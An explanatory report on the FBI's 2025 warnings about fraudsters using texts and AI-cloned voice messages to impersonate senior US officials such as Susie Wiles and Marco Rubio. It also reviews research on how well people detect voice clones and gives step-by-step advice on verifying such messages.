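# The FBI's 2025 warnings about AI voice messages impersonating senior US officials

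## What the FBI warned about in May and December 2025

In 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) twice warned the public that unknown people were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The impostors sought information, money and access to the recipients' accounts. In its first warning, dated 15 May, the FBI said the activity had begun in April 2025. In its second, dated 19 December, it said the activity had begun in 2023 and described the approach in far more detail. Between the two warnings, the press reported impersonations of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

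Both warnings are public service announcements (PSAs), short notices that the FBI publishes through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The center, which dates from May 2000, takes complaints from victims of online crime through its website. Its analysts group related complaints, refer them to law enforcement and can sometimes alert a bank in time to freeze a payment. By 2025 it was receiving almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which also lists 37 PSAs for the year, on subjects including check fraud and North Korean hacking.

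Both FBI texts use some jargon. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up login details, personal data or money, and spear phishing is phishing by email aimed at a chosen person or group. Smishing is the same trick by text message (SMS or MMS). Vishing is phishing by voice. The FBI defines it here as the use of "voice memos", which are recordings sent as messages, though elsewhere the word usually covers live phone calls. CyberScoop's headline, *FBI warns of fake texts, deepfake calls impersonating senior U.S. officials*, blurs this distinction a little by referring to calls (a deepfake is a synthetic imitation of a real person). The distinction matters because an impostor sending a recording doesn't have to perform live, and the listener can't interrupt with a question.

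Voice cloning is the use of AI to imitate a particular person's speech from recordings of them. Senior politicians' voices are easy to clone because hours of their speech are public. In the best-known earlier case, New Hampshire voters received a fake recording of President Joe Biden days before the state's 2024 primary, advising Democrats not to go to the polls. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind it, $6 million, according to CyberScoop. In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated text, images, audio and video for fraud and extortion. The FBI therefore already knew about the technique by May 2025, but the run of messages in the names of senior officials, many of them sent to other officials, was new.

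### The warning of 15 May

In the May notice, *Senior US Officials Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, the FBI wrote that "malicious actors" had been impersonating senior US officials since April 2025. Many of their targets were current or former senior federal or state officials, or contacts of those officials. The immediate goal was to get into personal accounts.

In May, the FBI described a two-stage method. The impostor first establishes rapport by text or AI-generated voice message, then sends a malicious link, claiming it will move the conversation to a different messaging platform. Following the link is one way the impostors get into the target's account.

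The FBI said that people who run such schemes have traditionally used the second platform to deliver malware or to send the target to a site they control that steals user names and passwords. It also said that they typically use software to generate phone numbers that belong to no particular phone or subscriber. Both statements describe common criminal practice, so what happens after a target clicks the link is less certain than some coverage suggests. The FBI did not say it had found a password-stealing site or a number generator in this case, though the passage is easy to read that way.

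The FBI worried more about the people an impostor could reach through a stolen account. It wrote that an impostor with access to an official's account could use the trusted contact information there to target other officials, or their associates and contacts. The impostor could also pose as one of those contacts to ask for information or funds. In May, the FBI said only that all of this "could" happen.

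### The update of 19 December

The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), covers more groups of people. The FBI now specified that the impostors had posed as senior state government officials, White House officials, Cabinet-level officials (the heads of the main federal departments and others of that rank) and members of Congress. It also named officials' family members and personal acquaintances among the targets. In May it had told readers not to assume that a message from "a senior US official" was authentic, and in December it extended this advice to messages from current or former officials.

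It also said that the first contact is usually an ordinary text message. The impostor briefly discusses a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately asks to move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. These apps scramble messages so that only the devices in the conversation can read them. The FBI did not explain why the impostors want to move. One likely reason is that an account on such an app shows whatever name and photograph its owner has chosen, while a text message from a stranger shows only a number. Few people in Washington would have found the request odd in 2025. CyberScoop pointed out in May that, according to news reports, high-ranking members of the Trump administration were coordinating policy from personal phones and through third-party versions of apps like Signal.

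On the encrypted app, the impostor may again discuss a topic the target knows, or turn to current events or bilateral relations. The FBI specifically mentioned questions about trade and security policy negotiations. The impostor may also offer a meeting with the president or another high-ranking official, or say that the target is being considered for a seat on a company's board of directors.

Then the impostor asks for something. The FBI listed four requests:

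- an authentication code, a one-time code that proves control of an account, which lets the impostors sync their own device with the target's contact list;
- personal information and copies of sensitive documents, such as a passport;
- a wire transfer to a financial institution overseas, under false pretenses;
- an introduction to someone the target knows.

The offers may make the requests seem less suspicious. A person who expects to meet the president would not be surprised if an aide asked for a passport copy, and a prospective board member might well expect paperwork. The FBI did not pair particular offers with particular requests, so this connection is a guess, but it would explain why the impostors spend time on flattery when they could send a link at once.

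The order of the stages can vary. A diagram accompanying the FBI's text shows an impostor doing "one or more" of several things once the conversation is on the encrypted app, including asking about US policy and requesting a wire transfer. For some targets, then, the conversation alone may be enough for the impostor to steal information. A trade negotiator could reveal the state of the talks to a supposed Cabinet member without clicking on a link or sending a code.

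Both FBI notices named AI-generated voice messages, alongside texts, as a tool of the scheme. If most first contacts are texts, then most conversations do not start with a cloned voice. It may come later, to settle doubts. The FBI did not say when the voice messages usually arrive or how many targets ever heard one.

### How one contact list leads to the next

The impostors ask for authentication codes as well as wire transfers. A footnote to the FBI's December notice, which the website LI Life Politics reprinted in full, explains how a code helps them reach new targets. Once they have a victim's contact list, they send a new round of text or voice messages to the people on it, posing as that victim or as "another notable figure" the new target could plausibly expect to hear from.

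If a former governor believes that a White House aide is writing to him and sends the code, the impostors get the names and numbers of his old staff, his donors, his relatives and several serving officials. They can then write to a donor as the governor. They might write to a serving official as a member of Congress who is also on the list, since the list gives them a fair idea of who knows whom. Anyone who sends a code in turn gives them another list. Asking a victim for an introduction also helps them reach new people, without any technical step, because the victim personally vouches for the impostor.

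The chain helps to explain why relatives and acquaintances are among the targets in the December warning. They may have little that an impostor wants, but they and the official are in each other's contacts. The chain also means that the impostor doesn't have to pose as someone famous. A person several steps along it may get a message that appears to come from a colleague or cousin, and have no reason to connect it with an FBI warning about Cabinet members.

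The FBI's December warning is also firmer than the May one about stolen contacts, since it describes what impostors do with them instead of what they could do.

| | FBI, 15 May 2025 | FBI, 19 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of activity | April 2025 | At least 2023 |
| People impersonated | "Senior US officials", with no further detail | Senior state, White House and Cabinet-level officials; members of Congress; in later rounds, earlier victims |
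| Targets | Many are current or former senior federal or state officials and their contacts | Individuals, including officials' family members and personal acquaintances |
| Methods | Texts and AI-generated voice messages; rapport; a malicious link that poses as a move to another platform | Texts and AI-generated voice messages; a quick move to Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp; talk and offers; then requests |
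| Aims | Access to accounts, then further targets, information or funds | No general statement; the requests are for codes, documents, money and introductions |

A malicious link was central to the FBI's description of the scheme in May. The December description doesn't include it, although the FBI still advises against clicking on links. The impostors may have changed their method, or the FBI may have learned more about a second way of gaining access, but it is unclear from the two notices which is the case.

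### What the FBI left out

The FBI did not name the impersonated officials or the culprits in either notice. It also did not say how many people were contacted or deceived, how much money was lost in total, or how it knew that AI had generated the voices. CyberScoop said in May that the warning gave few details. Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported that the FBI had not immediately answered when asked how many people had received the messages and whether financially motivated criminals or state-aligned actors were behind them. The FBI did not answer either question in its December notice.

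It is unclear from the requests whether the motive was fraud or espionage. A request for a wire transfer to a foreign bank looks like ordinary fraud, and questions about trade and security negotiations look more like espionage. But a thief may ask about policy only to keep the conversation going, and a spy may also want money.

The IC3's statistics on government impersonation mostly cover a different kind of fraud from the one in the 2025 warnings, because the category includes anyone who poses as a government official to collect or extort money. In its annual report, the FBI counted 32,424 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $797.9 million, and its page on fraud trends listed the May notice as further reading directly beneath the rounded totals. Complaints had nearly doubled from about 17,300 in 2024, as Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up*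 (2026) reported. The FBI's September notice, *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), reported nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. Those scammers mostly telephone, and in the majority of complaints they accuse the victim of a crime and threaten arrest, whereas the people in the 2025 warnings flatter a chosen target by text.

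Of the 2025 complaints about government impersonation, 260 mentioned AI, with losses of $7.06 million. This narrower figure comes closer to the toll of this scheme but does not measure it either. Some of these complaints surely concern other scams, and the count may also miss victims of this one. It includes only complaints that refer to AI, and a victim who believed the voice was real would have no reason to mention AI. Someone who lost an account but no money might file under identity theft or phishing, since each complaint has only one crime type. Officials may never file with IC3 at all, because the FBI also told victims to contact their own security officials. The scheme's toll is therefore unknown, and the 260 complaints are neither a minimum nor a maximum for it.

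### What the earlier start date does to the word "campaign"

In December the FBI dated the activity back to 2023, although in May it had described an "ongoing" campaign that was about a month old. The earlier date makes it much harder to believe that one group sent a single burst of messages a few months into a new administration. In 2023 Joe Biden was president, and other people ran the White House and the departments. If the impostors used the names of serving officials then, they must have changed nearly all the federal names since. Anyone who blames the Trump administration's phone habits also has to explain the messages sent two years earlier.

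The FBI may have revised the timeline because it linked older messages to the same people, for instance through phone numbers or accounts, or because it went back through its files and found earlier cases of the same kind, whoever was behind them. CyberScoop reported the change in December as a revised timeline for an ongoing effort by unknown actors, and Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* called it "a years-long impersonation campaign", which is close to the first explanation. The FBI's own wording is less definite. It kept "campaign" in the title of its warning, but the opening sentence refers to "activity dating back to 2023" by "malicious actors", and the FBI did not say that the same people had sent the messages throughout.

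The contact-list chain does not show whether one group or several were responsible. A single group could keep going for years by working from one list to the next. But the method is easy to copy, since it takes a phone number, a messaging account, some knowledge of the target's work and, at most, a voice-cloning tool. Several unconnected groups could produce everything the FBI described. "Campaign" is therefore safest as a label for a way of operating, and linking a similar impersonation to the same people requires separate evidence, even if it took place in the same months.

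## The impersonations of Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio, and what is known of the culprits

The impersonations of Wiles and Rubio became public between the FBI's May and December warnings. The evidence for the Wiles case comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, while the evidence for the Rubio case comes from a State Department cable, an internal message to American embassies and consulates, which several news organizations obtained. The culprits in both cases remain publicly unknown, and so does whether they are connected to the people the FBI described.

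### Susie Wiles, May 2025

On 29 May 2025, two weeks after the FBI's first warning, The Wall Street Journal reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff and the co-manager of his 2024 campaign. Over several weeks, the impostor texted and called senators, governors, business executives and others, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some of them at first took the texts for official White House requests.

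The impostor apparently had Wiles's contacts. She told associates that someone had hacked them from her personal phone, not her government one, according to The Standard's *US probes effort to impersonate White House Chief of Staff WSJ reports*. Trump said, "They breached the phone." But the claim may have begun as an inference. A senior White House official said at the time that Wiles suspected a hack because the impostor contacted only high-profile people on her list, according to Ronald (2026) in *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages*. That inference is reasonable, but the pattern would fit equally well if the impostor had copied the list from another computer or an online backup. NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator* gave a different version of the Journal's story, in which federal officials told Wiles about the hack. If they did, they may have had technical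 evidence, but none appears to have become public.

The use of AI is also uncertain. Some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like Wiles, and the Journal reported only that AI may have generated it. Senator Rick Scott of Florida is one of the few recipients to have spoken under his own name. "It took me a second to realize it wasn't her," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio deepfake scam underscores the 'explosion' of AI voice impersonation*. Wiles ran Scott's 2010 campaign for governor, so he had good reason to know her voice. The imitation was probably good, given his account, but he could not tell from listening whether a machine had produced it. If Scott and the caller had a real conversation, a recording would not have been enough, and the caller needed either real-time voice software or a talent for mimicry.

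The Journal's report, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), described several clues to the impersonation, none of which concerned the sound of the voice. The calls and texts did not come from Wiles's number, and many of the messages were ungrammatical and more formal than her usual style. Some lawmakers grew suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer herself, and in one case when the impostor asked for a cash transfer.

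However, these accounts come from people who had noticed something. A recipient who answered the questions without suspecting anything would have had nothing to report, at least until the news broke. The White House official said that many recipients were skeptical, so some may not have been.

A White House official confirmed on 30 May that the government was investigating. FBI officials had told the White House that they did not suspect a foreign country and were still trying to work out the goal, according to a Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. This is the closest thing to an official attribution in the case, but it is early and secondhand, and it does not identify a culprit. Krebs on Security thought the impostors seemed to want money and were not particularly sophisticated. The request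 for cash supports that view, but the questions about Trump fit it less well, unless the impostor was only making conversation.

### Marco Rubio, June and July 2025

The State Department sent its cable to all diplomatic and consular posts on 3 July 2025. *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, by Hudson and Natanson, broke the story in The Washington Post. The Associated Press and CBS News obtained copies of the cable, and Reuters also saw it, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The cable's wording is therefore well established, but all four news organizations relied on the same document, so their reports do not independently confirm what the impostor did.

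According to the State Department cable, an "unknown actor" created a Signal account in mid-June with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov, which was not Rubio's real email address. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two got voicemails on Signal, and one got a text message with an invitation to talk there, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department also said that someone had impersonated other staff by email.

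The department stated in the cable that the impostor had used AI, but it was less certain about the motive, writing that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals" and to gain access to information or accounts. In the published passages, the department doesn't explain how it knew that the voice was synthetic. Its investigators may have had the voicemails, if the recipients kept them. The claim that AI also wrote the texts is harder to check, because a person who had read a few of Rubio's messages could also imitate his style in a short text.

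In the Associated Press report *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) cited two unnamed officials. One said the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The other said the department still thought it "prudent" to warn its employees and foreign governments, particularly because foreign efforts to compromise information security were increasing. Hudson and Natanson, however, reported that it was unclear whether any of the five had replied. Both accounts can be true, since a minister could have answered a message and given nothing away. But the claim that the hoaxes were unsuccessful comes from an anonymous official whose department had reason to play the incident down.

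The warning made sense even if all five attempts had failed, because an impostor can try again with little effort. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that cloning a voice like Rubio's takes 15 to 20 seconds of audio. The user uploads it to a commercial service, clicks a button to claim permission and types the words. Farid considered voicemails particularly effective. In the cable, the department saw no direct cyber threat to itself, but it worried that an impostor who fooled a recipient could get information that others had shared with that person.

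The Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the State Department's security service, took on the investigation. The cable asked diplomats to report further attempts to the bureau and people outside the department to report them to IC3. The FBI declined to comment on the case.

A deepfake video had already circulated that spring in which Rubio appeared to say that he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite internet service (Michigan Public, *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, 2025). The video was public disinformation, which the Ukrainian government rebutted, and nothing in the reporting connects its maker with the person who left the voicemails.

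### The Russian email operation in the same cable

The cable also described a second operation, which does have a suspected culprit. From April 2025, a hacking group targeted the personal Gmail accounts of think tank scholars, journalists, former State Department officials, and activists and dissidents based in Eastern Europe. The hackers posed as a State Department official and invited their targets to a meeting. They were trying to get each target to link an outside application to their Gmail account, which would "almost certainly" have given the hackers lasting access to its contents. Companies working with the department attributed the operation to a group associated with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

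CBS News, summarizing the cable, called the Gmail operation separate from and unrelated to the Rubio impersonation, so this attribution does not carry over to the Rubio impostor. The cable describes both operations, both used the State Department's name, and the Gmail operation shares a date, April 2025, with the FBI's first dating of the campaign it warned about. But the Gmail hackers invented an official instead of impersonating a real one, and the account of their method includes no cloned voice.

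### A second Wiles impostor, in 2026

It emerged in August 2026 that Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister on 20 July, had exchanged texts with someone posing as Wiles. An unnamed British official said the messages were brief and that Burnham quickly grew suspicious and reported them, according to The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). The British embassy in Washington raised the matter with the White House.

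Burnham then confirmed the exchange, saying that it contained "nothing of consequence" and that he was not embarrassed, The Spectator Australia (2026) reported. The dates are less clear. ThePrint reported that the messages began before he took office and continued afterwards, but a person briefed on them told Politico that the exchange took place after he became prime minister. ThePrint also reported that there was no phone call or video conversation, so the case offers no evidence of a cloned voice.

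A White House official told both CNN and NOTUS that the incident "had nothing to do with the Chief of Staff's devices being hacked". That may well be true. The impostor needed Burnham's number, not access to Wiles's phone, and it is unknown how he or she got it. Ronald reported that phishing attempts against people associated with Wiles had continued in recent months. Her name was still useful to an impostor more than a year after the first case made headlines. It may be even more useful abroad, because Scott knew how Wiles talks and a new foreign leader probably would not.

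### Whether the cases belong to the FBI's campaign

The FBI has not publicly tied any of these cases to its warnings. The closest thing to a link is in the Rubio cable, where the State Department wrote that the effort resembled a May 2025 impersonation of other senior officials, which the FBI had investigated. CBS News did not specify whether this meant the Wiles case or the wider activity in the FBI's notice. The cases match some of the features described in the two notices but not others.

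| Feature in the FBI's warnings | "Wiles", 2025 | "Rubio", 2025 | "Wiles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Yes | Yes, in at least one case | Yes |
| AI-generated voice | Suspected, in phone calls | Yes, in voicemails, according to the cable | No voice contact, according to ThePrint |
| Move to an encrypted app | No public sign of one | One invitation to Signal | No public sign of one |
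| Request for a code, document, payment or introduction | Money, in one case | No public sign of one | No public sign of one |
| Use of a stolen contact list | Suspected | Unknown | Unknown |

The Rubio impostor comes closest in using Signal, and the first Wiles impostor in asking for money and in the suspected use of a stolen list, but these matches are loose. The officials refused to discuss what the Rubio and Burnham messages said, so the messages may have included a request for a code that the public accounts leave out.

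Even a close match would not identify the sender, because many different people might try something like this. In June 2025 Canadian authorities warned that scammers were using AI to pose as senior officials in calls and texts to steal money or information or plant malware. In 2024 David Cameron, then the British foreign secretary, had a video call with someone pretending to be Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine. The same year a deepfake caller posing as a senior Ukrainian official tried to get sensitive election information from Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The last two hoaxers posed as Ukrainians, so they fall outside the FBI's description. The evidence shows at most that the Wiles and Rubio impostors worked in a similar way to the people in the FBI's notices, at about the same time.

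### No public arrest or named suspect

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an arrest, a charge or a named suspect in the Wiles case, the Rubio case or the case of the messages to Burnham. The FBI's reported doubt about a foreign state's involvement applies only to the first Wiles case. For the Rubio case, Hudson and Natanson reported that the US authorities did not know who was responsible.

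*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports on another AI impersonation case. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took at least $129 million from companies. The men allegedly used AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers so that accounting staff would send large wire transfers. Lawyers for one of them deny that he was involved. The indictment concerns corporate fraud between July 2024 and February 2026, and Kapko does not connect it with messages impersonating US officials.

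The case suggests why people who impersonate officials may be harder to catch. Investigators of a $129 million fraud can follow transfers through banks in several countries. The public record contains one request for cash and no payment in the Wiles case, and no request in the Rubio case. Investigators may also have made progress that isn't public. In the fraud case, Spanish police arrested the first of the three men on 17 June, but the Justice Department didn't announce the charges until 5 November.

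### How large the problem is

The named cases involve a handful of known recipients, while the national fraud statistics cover tens of thousands of complaints. News coverage has sometimes conflated the two. MeriTalk reported the FBI's figure of nearly $800 million in losses to government impersonation in 2025, then described texts and AI-generated voice messages from supposed senior officials as though they had caused those losses. But threats of arrest dominate that category. In its September 2026 notice, the FBI also counted 6,833 complaints since January 2025 about scams involving supposedly missed jury duty or court dates, and 3,322 about schemes against medical practitioners and similar targets. Some of these scammers also use AI to look like officials on video calls.

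The AI statistics are also a poor measure of this campaign. IC3 logged 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, but these cover every type of crime. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to the security news site SecureWorld. The 260 complaints that involved both AI and government impersonation make up about 1 percent of the AI complaints and less than 1 percent of the losses. SecureWorld called the $893 million a minimum because victims do not always recognize AI, but that does not help estimate how many people were contacted by someone impersonating Wiles or Rubio.

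The FBI issued a related warning in October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. Markovic (2026) reported in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that scammers could use AI to produce convincing voices, images and messages in the names of candidates and campaigns. They might ask for donations, sell merchandise that never arrives or promise a payout from a "campaign pool" if the candidate wins. Others send voters to a fake registration page to collect their personal details. Such schemes need large numbers of strangers, whereas the impostors in the 2025 warnings choose people who might expect to hear from an official. Many candidates are sitting members of Congress, so a donor who gets a voice message from a familiar congressman asking for money could be the target of either scheme.

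## How to check whether a message from an official is real

The best way to check a message is to contact the supposed sender through a number or channel that did not come from the message. Most of the FBI's other advice prepares recipients to do this or protects them until they do. The exception is its tip to listen closely to the voice, which little evidence supports.

### The checks in order

The FBI gave almost the same tips in May and December but didn't say what order to follow them in. Most of the steps below are the FBI's, arranged in an order chosen for this report.

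1. Pause before answering. The FBI's notices only imply this, by telling people to research the sender "before responding". The blunter "stop and think" comes from the ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an infographic from the FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation.
2. Don't move to another app, click a link or open an attachment. The FBI says to leave links and attachments alone until the sender's identity is certain. It doesn't explicitly say to refuse a change of app, but the impostors ask for one almost at once, so it makes sense to refuse until the later checks succeed.
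3. Examine the phone number, email address, links and spelling. The FBI warns that scammers often use slight variations on the real details.
4. Find a phone number for the person independently. This is the FBI's advice.
5. Call that number and ask whether the person sent the message. This is also the FBI's advice.
6. If doubt remains, ask the relevant security staff or the FBI, as the FBI itself suggests.

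Pausing and staying put come first because they cost only a little time, while a click may be impossible to undo.

The third check can expose a fake, for example through a misspelled address, but it can't show that a message is genuine. In September 2026 the FBI wrote that scammers often spoof authentic phone numbers, making a real number appear on the recipient's screen. In *Users really do answer telephone scams*, a study that ran ten mock phone scams on 3,000 people at a university, a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect in getting people to reveal their Social Security numbers. An unfamiliar number isn't proof of fraud either, since real officials also write from personal phones.

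For the fourth check, a recipient can verify the message through a number saved from earlier dealings, an official website or a mutual colleague. The check should not rely on anything in the message itself, and *Deepfakes and Vishing*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, applies this to links and QR codes.

A recipient who checks with the FBI also has to find its contact details independently. Scammers have created fake social media profiles of FBI staff and used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send people to copies of IC3's website, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). IC3 is not on social media. The safest options are to type IC3's web address by hand or look up the number of the nearest FBI field office.

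### Does listening closely help?

The FBI advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice because a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical", but that similarity is a better reason not to rely on one's ears. The ABA Foundation suggests asking whether the voice is "flat or unnatural". This would catch a bad clone, but several recent experiments have tested people on good clones.

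Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden call. They asked 300 listeners to judge whether single clips, on average about five seconds long, were real or AI-generated. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices might be artificial. This second task more closely resembles getting an unexpected voice message. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83 percent of the time. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11 percent, so the listeners weren't just saying yes to everything.

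Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. They tested 50 listeners on clones and real voices, and another 50 on clones, real voices and generic AI voices, which don't imitate anyone in particular. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones and real voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people about real voices and the output of 138 speech systems, old and new.

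| Experiment | Real voices judged real | AI voices judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones when generic AI voices were also present | 72% | 30% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 56% | 51% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64% | 71% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems only | 64% | 61% |

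In the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners did no better overall than the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. They judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Scam scripts may make AI voices harder to recognize. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), people and AI voices read the same openings of fraudulent calls, including pauses and "um"s. Listeners tended to treat these hesitations as signs of a human and got only 37.5 percent of their answers right. But the study had only 22 listeners and used generic AI voices.

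It's also unclear what people should listen for. Barrington and colleagues found that their weakest listeners relied on breathing more than their best ones did. By contrast, Ivory and colleagues found that breathing was the only one of the eight cues they asked about that was associated with more correct answers. But Lavan and colleagues had edited the breaths out of the recordings used in the Ivory study, so it is hard to know what the successful listeners heard. Confidence isn't much help either. On a five-point scale, listeners in the Ivory study rated their confidence at 3.83 when they were right and 3.74 when they were wrong. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned speech but did not make them better at recognizing it.

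The listeners in most of these experiments did not know the speakers, and someone who knows an official well may do better. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people rated clones of their friends' voices as less trustworthy than real recordings, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. The study measured trust rather than detection, but its results fit Rick Scott's account of recognizing after a moment that the caller was not Wiles. But participants in most of the experiments knew to look for fakes, and a busy person who isn't looking for them may do worse.

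Barrington and colleagues also suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 77 percent for unscripted speech and 57 percent for scripted speech, although the unscripted clips tended to be longer. Listeners can't question a voice memo. On a live call, a question that only the real person could answer seems more useful, because the listener can judge the answer as well as the sound.

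### What happens to 100 messages judged by ear

Suppose that a group of people receives 100 unexpected voice messages from officials and that 50 are fake. This is purely an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. If the recipients perform as well as the listeners who judged single clips for Barrington and colleagues, they will miss 39.2 percent of the fakes and reject 32.6 percent of the real messages:

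- fakes accepted: 50 × 0.392 = 19.6
- real messages rejected: 50 × 0.326 = 16.3

They would therefore accept about 20 fakes and reject about 16 real messages. Of the 53 messages they accepted, 37 percent would be fake, compared with 50 percent before listening. That reduction is far too small for anyone deciding whether to send a passport copy. With the error rates from the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, the risk would have fallen only to 48 percent.

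The result also depends on how common fakes are. If only 10 of the 100 messages were fake, the same listeners would accept 4 fakes and reject 29 real messages. Telling people to be more suspicious of voices could lead them to reject even more real ones. Müller and Choong found that accuracy on fakes had barely changed since a similar 2021 study, while accuracy on real voices had fallen from 73 to 64 percent. They interpret this as growing distrust of real speech.

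That may be partly right, but the newer game also contained newer fakes, and people judge a real voice differently depending on which other voices they hear with it. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 81 percent of real voices human when the other voices were generic AI voices, but only 62 percent of the same real voices when the others were clones.

### Calling back or asking for a secret word

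Calling back to verify a message works only if the recipient finds the number independently and reaches someone who knows whether the official sent it. Caller ID spoofing doesn't normally defeat this check, because faking the number on an incoming call doesn't redirect an outgoing one. The check fails if the number came from the message or from a fake website. It can also fail when the call reaches the right office, because an aide may not know what the official texted from a personal phone the night before. An aide who says "I'm not aware of that" has neither confirmed the message nor ruled it out, and still has to ask the official.

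Calling back is also awkward, because a mayor or junior diplomat may not want to appear to doubt a Cabinet secretary. An impostor can exploit that reluctance by saying the matter is confidential.

People who use a secret word need to agree on it in advance, somewhere an impostor can't see it. The FBI recommends one for family members, and the ABA Foundation and FINRA give similar advice. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study of seven pairs of relatives or friends, offers some support for the idea. In a simulated scam, one member of each pair got a call in the other's cloned voice, from the other's number. The participants found this highly persuasive and saw no immediate defense except a codeword. Their opinion doesn't show that codewords work under pressure.

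A secret word fails if the real person forgets it or if the two people have written it in a chat that an impostor can read. The recipient should ask for the word and never supply it, because a question such as "Is it still *pelican*?" gives it away. If someone overhears the word or says it to an impostor, the pair need a new one.

The two methods suit different relationships. A senator's daughter who gets a call from an unfamiliar number can ask for the agreed word at once, even if her father's phone is off. A foreign minister hearing from an American official for the first time has no agreed word, so his office has to call the State Department or the US embassy. For a large payment between people who know each other, it would be sensible to use both methods.

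### When the account is real but the sender isn't

If a message from a new number claims to come from a colleague who has changed phones, the FBI advises checking the new number through a platform the recipient has already confirmed or through a trusted source. The recipient can also call the colleague's old number and ask.

If an impostor has taken over the colleague's account, the message comes from the colleague's own number, with the colleague's photograph, and may appear below years of genuine conversation. A reply asking "Is this really you?" goes to the impostor, and a voice call made within the same app may too. The FBI's tip about new platforms and numbers doesn't cover this case well, because the number hasn't changed and the recipient confirmed the platform long ago.

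FINRA's rule fits better because it depends on what the sender asks for. Any request that involves money, access to an account or device, or sensitive information calls for a check through "a different, trusted channel". For a Signal message from a colleague, that could be an ordinary phone call or a conversation in person. If someone else may have the colleague's phone, it is safer to call an office landline or someone sitting near the colleague.

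### The FBI's sample text, step by step

The FBI's December notice includes a drawing of a text message on a phone, with the names and numbers blacked out. The message reads "let's schedule a Signal call" and gives a Signal number. Suppose a former governor gets this text from someone claiming to be a Cabinet secretary.

He first pauses, since the visible words set no deadline and he loses nothing by waiting an hour. He does not save the Signal number or call it to check. A call would connect him with whoever wrote the text, and a convincing voice would then seem like proof.

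Next he checks the number the text came from against his contacts. If he has a different number for the secretary, he has reason to be suspicious. If the numbers match, the text may still be spoofed, and if he has no number for the secretary, he learns nothing. In all three cases he goes on to the next step.

He calls the main number on the department's official website, or an aide he dealt with while in office, and asks whether the secretary texted him to arrange a Signal call. If the office says yes, he asks it to read out the Signal number and compares it with the one in the text, because the office might be thinking of a different message. He accepts the call only if the numbers match. If the office says no, he stops replying, keeps the text and reports it. If nobody knows, he asks the office to arrange the call itself and leaves the text unanswered. If the office doesn't respond, or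 he is still uneasy after its answer, he asks its security staff or the FBI.

### What senders can do

Officials can make these checks much easier. An official contacting someone new can have the office call first, or can tell the recipient to look up the office's public number and ask for a named aide, who will need to know about the message and the number it came from. Officials can also treat being checked as normal, which would make recipients feel less awkward about checking and impostors easier to catch.

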